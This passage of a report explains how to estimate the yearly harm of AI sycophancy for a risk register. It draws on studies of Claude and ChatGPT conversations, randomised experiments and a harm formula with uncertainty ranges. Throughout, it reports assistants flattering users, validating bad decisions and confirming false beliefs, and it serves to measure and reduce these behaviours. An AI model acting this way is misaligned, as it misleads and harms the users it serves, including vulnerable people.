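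The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, not just the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. About ten times as many conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. Some users told Claude that it had opened their eyes, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, about 270 conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it.

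Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because someone who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so. This is plausible if false alarms are rare. But even a perfect count would not show how many people Claude harmed. A man who thanks it for confirming that his colleagues are spying on him may have believed this for years, and if he ended a friendship with one of them, he might have done so anyway.

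The analysis also doesn't compare these rates with rates for human advice. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* wondered how much one can learn from the rates alone. The commenter would consider it a good record to have advised 10,000 people and accidentally talked fewer than 10 of them out of their ability to reason about the problem. People would get some bad advice without AI, although that does not excuse a product that advises millions.

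Anthropic's figures on change over time are harder to interpret. The company deletes most conversations after a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal conversations can't fully explain the increase.

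This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that sycophancy has been falling, but both could be true. Newer models might flatter less in response to the same question while users ask more personal questions or disclose more about themselves. Or users may send less feedback about ordinary mistakes as models make fewer of them, which would make worrying conversations a larger share of the remaining feedback. A register therefore needs more than a better test score to show that harm to users has fallen.

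### What a single conversation does to people

Cheng and colleagues tested models and also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they were in one of four disputes, each based on a forum post whose readers had blamed the writer. They then read a reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an assistant over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the assistant to treat the user's behaviour as either reasonable or unjustified.

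The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the sycophantic version than after the critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imagined dispute, varying the tone** | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| **Imagined dispute, varying the stated source** | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| **Real conflict, live chat** | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

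The live chat experiment is the closest to how people use assistants, and sycophancy's effect on willingness to repair the relationship was only a third as large there as in the first experiment. Cheng and colleagues also found that half of the participants who had read or received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person, compared with 75% of the others.

These are large effects for one short conversation, but they don't show how much harm sycophancy does compared with neutral advice. The critical assistant took the view that the user was in the wrong, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. If a neutral reply would have left people halfway between the two groups, sycophancy would account for only about a quarter of a point of the difference in the live chat. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because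 people often read neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral assistant, with a second model removing any validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so the result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that the choice of comparison matters a lot. An organisation that plans to make its assistant challenge users can use the full difference between sycophantic and critical replies as its estimate of the effect. One that plans only to remove flattery should expect a smaller effect.

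It is also uncertain whether the people who became less willing to apologise should have apologised. In the imagined disputes, forum readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. For the live chats, the researchers chose types of conflict in which reasonable people could support either side, partly so that participants' views could change. Some participants may have been right, and the critical assistant may have persuaded them to apologise unnecessarily. The researchers also chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone asks about a more serious conflict, such as a divorce.

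The experiments are good evidence that sycophancy can change judgements in the wrong direction, but they don't provide the 1% figure in Risk A, which is the share of validations that lead to a loss. Nobody followed the participants to find out whether they apologised or whether a relationship suffered, and there is no accepted way to convert half a point on a seven-point scale into healthy days.

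An experiment that records decisions comes closer to what a risk assessor needs. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a design that randomly assigns people to three groups. One group makes decisions without an AI conversation, one first talks to a chatbot about as sycophantic as consumer products, and one first talks to a more sycophantic chatbot. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of having an ordinary assistant at all, and comparing the last two shows the effect of more sycophancy. Many other studies mix up these effects. However, the conversations last at most four minutes, so the design still measures only immediate effects.

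Findings on self-image are mixed. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people discussed political issues such as gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that questioned them or, in most of the experiments, one without special instructions. The affirming chatbots made people rate themselves more highly. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on self-image after three weeks of conversations about personal problems. The different topics may explain the difference in results, or the boost may fade.

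### What several weeks of conversations do

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best evidence on slow effects. People who used the affirming assistant became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one, but the results are less alarming on closer inspection.

The researchers named four primary outcomes before the trial, and only one differed significantly between the two groups. People's preference for taking personal problems to friends and family rather than to the AI was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, among those with the affirming assistant. The affirming assistant had no statistically significant effect on how well people felt understood by other humans, how open they were to being wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with others.

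The fall in social satisfaction came from a planned exploratory analysis of a secondary measure. Such results deserve more caution, because a study that checks many outcomes is likely to find some differences by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues partly corrected for this, and the result remained significant. The effect was small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the affirming assistant was about as satisfied as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group, where the 50th would mean no difference.

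The affirming assistant was no better or worse for people's emotional wellbeing than the neutral or challenging ones. The researchers describe this result as consistent with other recent trials of similar length.

The trial could overstate the effects of ordinary use. All 16 conversation topics involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support is most likely to matter there. A typical user asks about such decisions less often. The trial could also understate the effects, because it lasted three weeks and people use commercial assistants for years. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects grow or level off after three weeks. An assessor who multiplied the three-week effect by 17 to cover a year would be assuming steady growth, for which there is no evidence.

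A separate experiment with 592 people may help to explain the change in social satisfaction. Compared with the neutral group, participants who discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic assistant expected that a friend, partner or relative would need slightly more effort to understand them, and they felt less need to talk about the problem further. If this leads people to skip conversations in which someone would have disagreed with them, the small change in satisfaction could understate the damage. In the three-week trial, though, people with the affirming assistant spent as much time with others as the other participants did.

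### Who is affected

Most people in these experiments were ordinary adults from online panels, and the effects were not limited to an obviously vulnerable group. In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues tested for stronger effects among people with weak social networks, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, and found none in the primary outcomes. Cheng and colleagues concluded that almost anyone could be susceptible, although in one experiment sycophancy had more effect on people with positive attitudes to AI.

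This evidence supports treating mild sycophancy as a widespread harm, but it provides little information about people in a crisis, who are unlikely to be answering paid surveys at the time.

The most widely quoted figures on ChatGPT users' mental health are OpenAI's weekly estimates, given earlier. About 560,000 users (0.07%) had possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million had signs of emotional reliance. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users, about 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

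These numbers would be high even if ChatGPT never harmed anyone. Among its 800 million weekly users, many will experience psychosis or think about suicide in any week, whatever software they use. To estimate the harm from ChatGPT, an assessor needs to know how these people would have fared without it. If it prolonged the illness of 1% of the 560,000 but persuaded 2% to see a doctor earlier, it might be doing more good than harm. The figure would still be 0.07%, the same as if ChatGPT had harmed all of them.

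The false alarms that OpenAI warns about may outnumber the real cases, as they can in tests for a rare disease. Suppose that 0.02% of users truly have signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system detects all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. The reported rate would be 0.07%, and five out of seven flags would be false alarms. The system may also miss people who hide their symptoms.

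A yearly risk register also needs a yearly total. That total is between 560,000 people, if the same people show these signs every week, and 29 million, if different people show them each week. The weekly figure doesn't show where in that range the total falls.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's responses to such users in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. It found that 92% of the replies from its updated GPT-5 model followed the company's guidelines, up from 27% for the previous version. A risk assessor can't use the remaining 8% to estimate how many of the 560,000 people ChatGPT fails each week, because OpenAI deliberately filled the test with cases likely to cause failures and warns that the error rates do not represent normal use. Clinicians also disagreed about what counts as a good reply, reaching the same judgement in 71% to 77% of cases.

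In the Claude analysis, about 1 in 300 conversations had signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Potential distortion and signs of actual distortion were both more common in these conversations. This may well mean that vulnerable people are at greater risk, but the same AI model rated vulnerability and distortion from the same text, so a conversation that seemed troubling in general could have received high ratings on both.

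Researchers can also start with people who have been harmed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Moore and colleagues of chat logs from "delusional spirals", in which a user's delusions grow over conversations with a chatbot. Such logs can show how an assistant responds as someone's beliefs become more extreme, which a survey cannot. But researchers who select logs because of how they ended can't work out how often such spirals happen. They also can't tell whether a particular reply made things worse without comparing these users with similar people who received the same kind of reply and recovered. An assessor can use such a study to describe a possible route to severe harm, but not to estimate its probability.

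### The case for agreeable assistants

Agreeable assistants may also do people some good. If an organisation counts only the harm, it could make its product colder and leave users worse off. Sinan Aral's research group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy isn't convinced that the verdict against sycophancy is complete, and is running experiments on how people respond to different levels of it.

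There is solid evidence that people like talking to sycophantic assistants. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. The sycophantic group felt considerably more cared for and validated, and somewhat more certain about what to do, but the two groups rated the practical advice similarly. When 500 other people tried three unlabeled styles of assistant, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with a third expected by chance. During the three-week trial, people also consistently felt better after talking to the affirming assistant than to the others.

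This comfort could matter a lot to someone who has nobody else to talk to. In the Claude analysis, about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence involved people whose other sources of support had broken down.

But people's approval is a poor measure of benefit. In the Claude feedback data, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more positively than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, probably because these users often expressed regret. Ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because people who have been misled don't know it.

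The comfort also didn't seem to last. After three weeks, people with the affirming assistant had no better emotional wellbeing than those with the neutral one, and they did not feel better understood by other people. But if a user feels better for an hour on each of 100 evenings, that is still a benefit, even if a later survey doesn't detect it.

An assistant can be kind without agreeing. In an example from OpenAI, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The recommended reply acknowledges that he is frightened, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this and encourages him to contact someone he trusts or a doctor. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, humanlike tone did not change sycophancy's effect on people's judgements, which suggests that the harm comes from what the assistant endorses. An assistant that stayed warm but stopped giving that endorsement might still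 provide much of the comfort.

Warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite their earlier work, which found that training models to be warmer could also make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A register should count lost comfort as a downside of reducing sycophancy only if an honest, friendly assistant would not provide the same comfort.

### How well each input is known

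An assessor can be much more confident about some of these inputs than others.

| Input | How well known | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **How often models affirm users in tests** | Well, for 2025 models | Large tests of 11 models, though the rate depends on how researchers treat unclear replies |
| **How often assistants distort users' beliefs in real use** | Roughly for Claude, poorly for other assistants | 1.5 million conversations, but an AI model did the rating |
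| **Effect of one conversation on judgement** | Direction fairly well, size poorly | Randomised experiments, but the effect depends on the comparison |
| **Effect over several weeks** | Roughly | One large trial with small effects and several null results |
| **Effect over years** | Unknown | No trial has lasted long enough |
| **Number of users in a vulnerable state** | Roughly | Company estimates of rare conditions, with an unknown share of false alarms |
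| **How much assistants harm or help those users** | Unknown | No comparison with similar people who did not use the product |
| **Share of validations that lead to a real loss** | Unknown | No study has followed people's money, relationships or health |

The last input decides whether Risk A ranks above the data breach, and it would be hard to measure even with a larger version of the existing experiments. Suppose researchers gave one group validation and another honest advice, and that 5% of people would suffer a loss within a few months even with honest advice. If validation raised this figure to 6%, the researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. If validation raised it only to 5.1%, the point at which the two risks are equal, the researchers would need about 750,000 people per group. Only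 a company with a very popular assistant could run an experiment that large. Other assessors will have to [estimate the share from indirect evidence and give a wide range](#estimating-the-total-harm-from-many-small-effects).

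## Estimating the total harm from many small effects

An assessor who can't run an experiment that large can still estimate the yearly total by multiplying four numbers:

yearly harm = conversations per year × share showing the behaviour × added chance of a bad outcome × harm per outcome

For Risk A, the assistant that validates bad decisions, the estimate is 1 billion × 5% × 1% × one healthy day, or the 1,370 healthy life-years given earlier. Finding four numbers that describe the same conversations, and deciding how wrong each might be, takes much longer than multiplying them.

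### Where the numbers come from

The number of conversations comes from the product's usage logs. It should include only the kind of conversation that the other numbers describe. For Risk A, that means requests for advice, not requests for code. A company that sorts a random sample of its conversations by topic can get this number nearly right. A company that builds on someone else's model may know only how many customers it has and have to estimate how often they ask for advice.

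Reviewers estimate how often the behaviour occurs by reading a random sample of those conversations and marking the ones in which the assistant endorsed a bad decision. If they mark 100 of 2,000, sampling error gives a range of about 4% to 6%. Disagreement about what counts as a bad decision probably matters more, since one reviewer might mark 3% of the same conversations and another 9%.

The added chance is the probability of a loss with the current assistant minus the probability under the alternative. Suppose 6% of people suffer a loss after the assistant validates their plan, and 5% of similar people would suffer one after honest advice. The added chance is 1 percentage point, so an assessor who entered 6% would overstate the harm sixfold. The right alternative depends on what the organisation might do. If it plans to retrain the assistant, the alternative is the same assistant giving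 honest advice. If it might withdraw the product, the alternative is whatever people would do without it, which could include asking a friend who also tells them what they want to hear.

Nobody has measured this number, so the assessor has to estimate its parts and combine them. Nuclear and aerospace engineers do this for accidents too rare to count, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment, which multiplies the chances of the steps that lead to an accident. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI systems. Its simplest example multiplies the chance that a system has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse does harm.

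Two steps may be enough for Risk A. Suppose validation leads 5% of users to go ahead with a bad plan they would otherwise have dropped, and 20% of those users suffer a loss as a result. The added chance of a loss is then 5% × 20% = 1%. The team can check each step separately by asking users a month later whether they went ahead, and by looking up how often new restaurants close. But the 20% has to describe the users whom validation persuaded to go ahead. They may have had good reason to drop their plans, so the failure rate for all new restaurants could be too low.

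Harm per outcome is how long the harm lasts multiplied by how bad it is. A person whose health is a tenth below full for ten days loses one healthy day. The formula uses the average loss, which a few serious cases can raise far above the typical loss. The figure should also include losses to people who never used the assistant, such as the wife of a man who puts the couple's savings into a friend's restaurant.

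### Counting each harm once

The man might discuss the restaurant with the assistant on five evenings, but he can lose his savings only once. If users discuss each bad decision five times on average, Risk A's 50 million validations concern only 10 million decisions. If the 1% added chance applies per decision, the total falls to 100,000 healthy days, or about 270 life-years. The assessor therefore has to check whether the evidence gives the added chance per conversation or per decision, and count the same unit in the logs.

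Several register entries can also include the same loss. A reply that gets a sum wrong, compliments the user and endorses his plan could appear under factual agreement, praise and validation, and perhaps under overreliance as well. The easiest way to avoid double counting is to calculate one total for all of these entries and then divide it among them.

An assessor can also count financial losses twice. If the harm per outcome already includes months of worry about lost savings, the assessor shouldn't convert the savings into healthy days and add those too, unless losing the money caused further harm.

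### A range for the total

The central estimate of 1,370 life-years needs a range. If the team knows the number of conversations well, but each of the other three numbers could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, then the share lies between 1.7% and 15%, the added chance between 0.33% and 3%, and the harm per outcome between a third of a day and three days. The team treats these as 95% ranges, so it expects the true value to fall outside each one time in twenty.

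Multiplying the three lowest values gives 51 life-years, and multiplying the three highest gives about 37,000. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because all three numbers would rarely be wrong in the same direction at once. A better method is to assume that each number is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The true value is then as likely to be more than three times the estimate as less than a third of it, and it can't fall below zero. For independent log-normal numbers, we square the logarithms of the factors, add the squares, take the square root and convert back:

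combined factor = exp(√[(ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)²]) = 3^√3 ≈ 6.7

Dividing and multiplying 1,370 by 6.7 gives a range of roughly 200 to 9,200 life-years. If the team prefers ranges of other shapes, it can use a spreadsheet to draw thousands of random values for each input, and then look at the spread of the results.

The figure of 1,370 is now the median, so the true total is equally likely to be above or below it. The average is higher, at about 2,200, because the true total could exceed 1,370 by much more than it could fall short of it. Expected harm is an average, so a register should identify its figure as the median or the average.

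Risk B, the data breach, also needs a range around its central estimate of 137 life-years. Suppose the 10% chance of a breach could be wrong by a factor of 2, and the number of affected users and the loss per user by a factor of 3 each. The combined factor is about 5.5, which gives a range of 25 to 750 life-years. This range is for the yearly average. Most years will have no breach and no loss, but a year with a breach would have a loss of about 1,370 life-years.

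Risk A is probably larger than Risk B, even though their ranges overlap between 200 and 750. For Risk B to be larger, Risk A would have to be near the bottom of its range and Risk B near the top of its own. If the ranges are right and the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, there is about a 96% chance that Risk A is larger.

### When the errors are related

The factor of 6.7 holds only if the three errors are independent, and they may not be. If the team studied mostly users who had written in to complain, all three numbers would be too high, because the sample would contain too many validations, too many people who acted on them and too many serious losses.

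| How the three errors are related | Combined factor | Range in healthy life-years |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 6.7 | 200 to 9,200 |
| **Correlation of 0.5 between each pair** | 15 | 93 to 20,000 |
| **Always wrong together, by the same factor** | 27 | 51 to 37,000 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that Risk A is the larger falls from 96% to 92%.

Errors can also cancel. A reviewer who defines "bad decision" broadly will mark more conversations, but the extra ones will be milder and less likely to end in a loss. The total may hardly change, because the larger share of marked conversations is offset by a smaller added chance of loss in each. The errors cancel only if both numbers use the same definition. Otherwise the total will be wrong, and the calculated range won't account for the error.

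### Which number to study first

If all three numbers are uncertain by a factor of 3, learning any one of them exactly would reduce the combined uncertainty from a factor of 6.7 to a factor of 4.7. But the added chance is much less certain than the other two numbers, and a factor of 10 either way (0.1% to 10%) seems more realistic. The total then ranges from about 85 to 22,000 life-years.

| What the team learns exactly | Combined factor that remains |
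|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 16 |
| **Share showing the behaviour** | 13 |
| **Harm per outcome** | 13 |
| **Added chance of a bad outcome** | 4.7 |

The added chance is also the only number that could reverse the ranking by itself, which would happen if it were below 0.1%. Even with the share at 1.7%, the bottom of its range, Risk A would cause about 460 life-years of harm, more than three times the estimate for the breach.

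The team only needs good evidence about whether the added chance is above or below 0.1%. It can also study a step that happens more often than the loss itself. If validation raised the share of people who go ahead with a bad plan from 40% to 45%, researchers could detect that with about 1,500 people per group, compared with 8,000 for a rise in losses from 5% to 6%. They would still need other evidence on how often such plans end in a loss.

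### Many people at small risk

A team that concentrates on the few users who seem most vulnerable can miss most of the harm. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained why in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), using the example of Down's syndrome, which is much more common among babies of older mothers. For mothers under 30 the risk was only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and therefore 51% of those with the syndrome. The risk was 13.1 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44 and higher still for older mothers, but mothers aged 40 and over had so few babies that they had only 13% of the affected ones.

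The same could be true of Risk A. Suppose that 1 million of its 100 million users have a 10% chance of harm in a year, and the other 99 million have a 0.4% chance. The high-risk group would suffer 100,000 harms and everyone else about 396,000. Fully protecting the high-risk group would still leave about four-fifths of the harms.

*Distribution of Major Health Risks*, an analysis of global disease burden data, also found Rose's pattern in the risk factors for stroke, heart disease, diarrhoea and lower respiratory infections. Predicting who will fall ill is also difficult. *How many future dementia cases would be missed* concludes that a programme aimed at high-risk people would miss most future cases of dementia. It cites a British study that tested four risk scores with cut-offs set to minimise false alarms, and 84% to 91% of cases occurred among people with a normal score. A system that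 tries to detect vulnerable users from their messages could similarly miss many of them.

*Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out, however, that targeting a high-risk group can be more efficient if most cases occur within it. If the vulnerable million had a 40% chance of harm and everyone else 0.1%, the vulnerable group would suffer 400,000 of about 500,000 harms. An assessor therefore needs some idea of how risk varies among users before choosing a remedy. Rose thought many diseases would need both approaches for a long time, but that finding and controlling the causes that affect everyone should come first.

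Organisations may still prefer to concentrate on vulnerable users. A measure can do a lot for a population while offering little to each person in it, which Rose called the prevention paradox. Halving the rate of validation in Risk A would prevent 250,000 harms a year, but the average user's chance of harm would fall only from 0.5% to 0.25%, so the company would get little credit for it. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes the result as an "individualising pull", which draws money and political attention towards the people who appear most at risk.

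Rose also warned that a cause is hardest to find when everyone is exposed to it. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would find only differences in susceptibility and conclude that the disease was genetic. Similarly, if an assistant flatters all its users about equally, comparing those who came to harm with those who didn't will show who is vulnerable but little about the effect of the flattery. To estimate how much the flattery raises the chance of harm, researchers have to compare different assistants, different versions of one assistant, or users before and after a change.

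### When everyone moves a little

Some slow harms, such as a user drifting away from friends over a year, have no per-conversation probability to enter in the formula. For these, the assessor can estimate how far the behaviour moves users along a scale, and then how many more users this puts at the harmful end.

Suppose that scores for social isolation follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that anyone more than two standard deviations above the average counts as severely isolated. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. Under these assumptions, 2.28% of users are severely isolated. If an assistant raises every user's isolation score by 0.1 standard deviations, everyone who was more than 1.9 standard deviations above the original average crosses the threshold, and the share rises to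 2.87%. Among 100 million users, that is about 600,000 more severely isolated people.

Few users would notice a change of 0.1 standard deviations, and a small trial would probably miss it. The fall in social satisfaction in the three-week trial described earlier was about twice as large. If all 100 million users moved by 0.2 standard deviations, about 1.3 million more people would be beyond the threshold, but most people don't discuss questionable decisions with an assistant as often as the participants did.

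These figures assume that everyone moves by the same amount. The result can be very different if only some users do.

| Who becomes more isolated | Average shift across all users | More people beyond the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone, by 0.1 standard deviations** | 0.1 | 600,000 |
| **A random tenth of users, by 1** | 0.1 | 1.4 million |
| **A random tenth of users, by 0.1** | 0.01 | 60,000 |
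| **The most isolated tenth of users, by 0.1** | 0.01 | 600,000 |

The most isolated tenth includes everyone just below the threshold, so shifting only these people adds as many severe cases as shifting everyone. In a trial of ordinary users, the average shift would be only 0.01, and researchers might conclude that the assistant was harmless. They should therefore publish how the whole distribution changed as well as the average.

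*Public mental health from an international perspective* describes Rose's finding that a population's average alcohol consumption closely tracks its share of problem drinkers, which suggests that whole populations move together. But Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, object that Rose compared different countries at one time and then assumed that a single country would change in the same way. In Mississippi from 1990 to 2003, they found that the distribution of body mass index (weight relative to height) became more lopsided, with the heaviest people gaining the most and little change at the lower end. The average and the share of people with obesity still rose together, with a correlation of 0.93, so such a correlation doesn't show that everyone has moved. An assistant's effects could be similarly uneven if people who are already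 isolated rely on it most.

In the harm formula, the assessor should enter only the difference the assistant made to each person's health, and include the smaller losses of people who stayed below the threshold. Each of the 600,000 people who crossed it moved by only 0.1 standard deviations, and most were already badly isolated. Counting each of them as a full case of severe isolation would make the total much too high, unless crossing the threshold has a consequence of its own, such as losing a job.

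### How air-pollution researchers estimate totals

Air-pollution researchers have been adding up small individual effects for decades. They use monitors and maps to estimate how much fine-particle pollution people breathe, and long-term studies to estimate how much it raises the death rate. They then apply that increase to the total number of deaths to estimate how many are due to pollution. Suppose a city has 10,000 deaths a year and pollution raises its death rate by 6%. Without pollution there would be 10,000 ÷ 1.06, or about 9,434 deaths, so pollution accounts for about 566 of the 10,000, although doctors could not identify which ones.

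In 2010 a UK government advisory committee, COMEAP, estimated that man-made particle pollution had an effect on mortality in 2008 equivalent to about 29,000 deaths, or 340,000 lost years of life. The committee thought it more reasonable that pollution had contributed to the earlier deaths of up to 200,000 people than that it had been the only cause of 29,000. It also warned that the true figures could be anywhere from a sixth to double its estimates. If we assume independent errors, the range for Risk A is wider, but not completely different in kind.

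The evidence behind the pollution figures is much stronger, however. The Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 American adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, it found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. Studies in many other countries have since found similar effects, and death registers count deaths reliably. Changes in pollution have also provided natural experiments. When a steel mill in Utah closed for about a year in the 1980s, fewer children went into hospital with breathing problems, and admissions rose again after it reopened.

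Research on sycophancy has no study as long as those on air pollution, and no register of bad decisions. Its one advantage is that it can use randomized experiments. Nobody can randomly assign people to cleaner air for ten years, but a company can randomly give some users a less agreeable assistant and compare what happens to them with what happens to other users.

### Two published methods for rating AI risks

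In the full method that Wisakanto and colleagues propose, assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios and place them in bands of likelihood and severity. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten. The lowest severity band starts at one death or $10 million in damage, the next at 20 deaths or $200 million, and the third at 700 deaths or $7 billion. A grid then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

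Risk A is practically certain and its harm is equivalent to about 34 deaths a year, so it gets level 5. A breach in Risk B would also be equivalent to 34 deaths. Its 10% chance lies on the border between the two highest likelihood bands, but both give level 5. The method therefore rates the two risks as equal, although Risk A's expected harm is ten times as large.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to look for "accumulation", in which small harms add up to a major one. But their report card shows the highest level among the scenarios in each group, not the sum. They chose this so that milder scenarios would not dilute the worst one, which is sensible for catastrophes. For a diffuse harm, though, the rating then depends on how assessors divide it into scenarios. If they split Risk A into five equal scenarios, each is equivalent to about seven deaths and gets level 4, so the report card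 shows a 4. Assessors can avoid this by writing one scenario that covers all users over the whole year.

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, take a different approach that needs no estimates of probability or loss. They used 816 expert annotations of reported AI incidents, each recording the type of harm and the group of people affected. They then ranked nine groups by how serious it is when AI harms them, from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9). Ordinary users are 6th and vulnerable groups 7th. The index for a type of harm depends on the share of its annotations that fall on each group:

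index = sum over all groups of (share of annotations) × (2 × rank − 1) / 18

This is a simpler way to write the area under a curve that Vei and colleagues use. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harms lowest, at 0.51.

The index uses shares rather than counts, so it doesn't reflect the number of people harmed. If every reported case of sycophancy affected ordinary users, its index would be 11/18, or 0.61, whether there were ten cases or 50 million. Ten incidents that all affected the general public would score higher, at 0.94. The index also bases severity on which group was affected, not on what happened to them, so a serious injury to an artist counts for less than a few wasted hours for a user.

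The index measures the average rank of the people affected, although Vei and colleagues present it as a measure of how concentrated harm is. A harm that fell entirely on artists would be as concentrated as possible but would score only 0.06. Averaging ranks also assumes that every step between groups is equal, and ordinal scales are supposed to be attractive partly because they don't require that assumption.

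The order of the harm types hardly changed when Vei and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring groups in the ranking up to five times, and the highest and lowest types kept their places even with 80% of the annotations removed. But larger changes to the group ranking matter a great deal, since political and economic harms could score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the order chosen.

| | Harm formula | Wisakanto and colleagues | Vei and colleagues |
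|---|---|---|---|
| **What the assessor needs** | Four numbers with ranges | Scenarios with bands of likelihood and severity | Incident reports and a ranking of affected groups |
| **Main assumption** | The four numbers describe the same conversations, and someone can estimate the added chance | The worst scenario represents the risk | Reported incidents are representative, and the groups are in the right order |
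| **If Risk A harmed twice as many people** | The total doubles | No change | No change if the same groups suffer |

The index may still help a regulator see which groups appear most often in incident reports. But it can't show whether Risk A is larger than Risk B, and people who lose money after bad advice seldom report an AI incident. The method of Wisakanto and colleagues is more useful for finding ways an assistant could cause serious harm, and its stepwise probabilities can supply the added chance in the harm formula.

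### The charge of false precision

A critic could object that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks more reliable than it is. In their review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that numerical scores can conceal uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. They say this is especially risky when organisations use the scores to compare different kinds of risk or allocate money, which is what a risk register is for.

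The criticism is fair if the register records "1,369.9 healthy life-years", but less so if it records "about 1,400, probably between 200 and 9,200". Rating the risk with a colour requires the same guesses as the formula. An assessor who gives Risk A a severity of 4 has assumed that it harms at least 100,000 people, but the matrix doesn't record the guesses behind that assumption, so a colleague who disagrees can't tell which one to challenge.

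Wisakanto and colleagues respond to this criticism by using broad bands and requiring assessors to write down their evidence and assumptions. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one, and they accept that different teams may not arrive at exactly the same risk levels. However, a 9% chance and an 11% chance can fall into different bands. A central estimate with a range avoids this problem.

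But the range is also a judgement, and people often make their ranges too narrow. If each of the three uncertain numbers in Risk A could be wrong by a factor of 10 instead of 3, the total would be between 25 and 74,000 life-years. Risk A would still probably be larger than the breach, but there would be about a one-in-seven chance that the breach was larger. An organisation could reasonably act on those odds if the remedy were cheap, and pay for more research first if it were expensive.

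The log-normal calculation also assumes that sycophancy does at least some harm. The added chance could be zero, or negative if agreeable replies comfort people enough to prevent some losses. The team should estimate the probability of each case separately. For example, if it gives a 20% chance that validation has no effect on losses, the average for Risk A falls by a fifth, from about 2,200 life-years to 1,760.

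Even with ranges, an organisation still has to decide whether different harms belong on one scale. Ziosi and colleagues note that economic, physical and social harms and violations of rights may seem impossible to compare, and they leave open how an organisation should combine them. A director who thinks a day of misery after a family quarrel should count for less than a day of illness can reduce the harm per outcome in the formula and see whether the ranking changes. Risk A ranks above the breach unless she counts each of its lost days as less than a tenth of a healthy day.

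## Writing the register entry and deciding what triggers action

After estimating the yearly harm from Risk A, the assistant that validates bad decisions, a team needs a place to record the estimate and a rule for acting on it. In an ordinary register, a risk's colour determines when the team acts. But a chronic risk can stay the same colour for years while its harm doubles, so the register needs extra fields or a different design.

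### Four designs for a register

| Design | Cost | Comparability | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matrix with severity bands for population totals** | Low, since it needs only a rough total for each risk | Rough, across all risks | Large changes within a band don't affect the score |
| **Separate register for chronic risks** | Moderate, mostly research and workshops | Poor, especially with acute risks | Nobody can rank the entries |
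| **Fully quantitative register** | High, since every risk needs several estimates | Best, if the ranges are honest | Guesses look like measurements, and teams leave out what they can't estimate |
| **Measured indicators with action thresholds** | High, since the team must keep sampling | Good between versions of one product, poor between different risks | Teams improve the indicator without reducing the harm |

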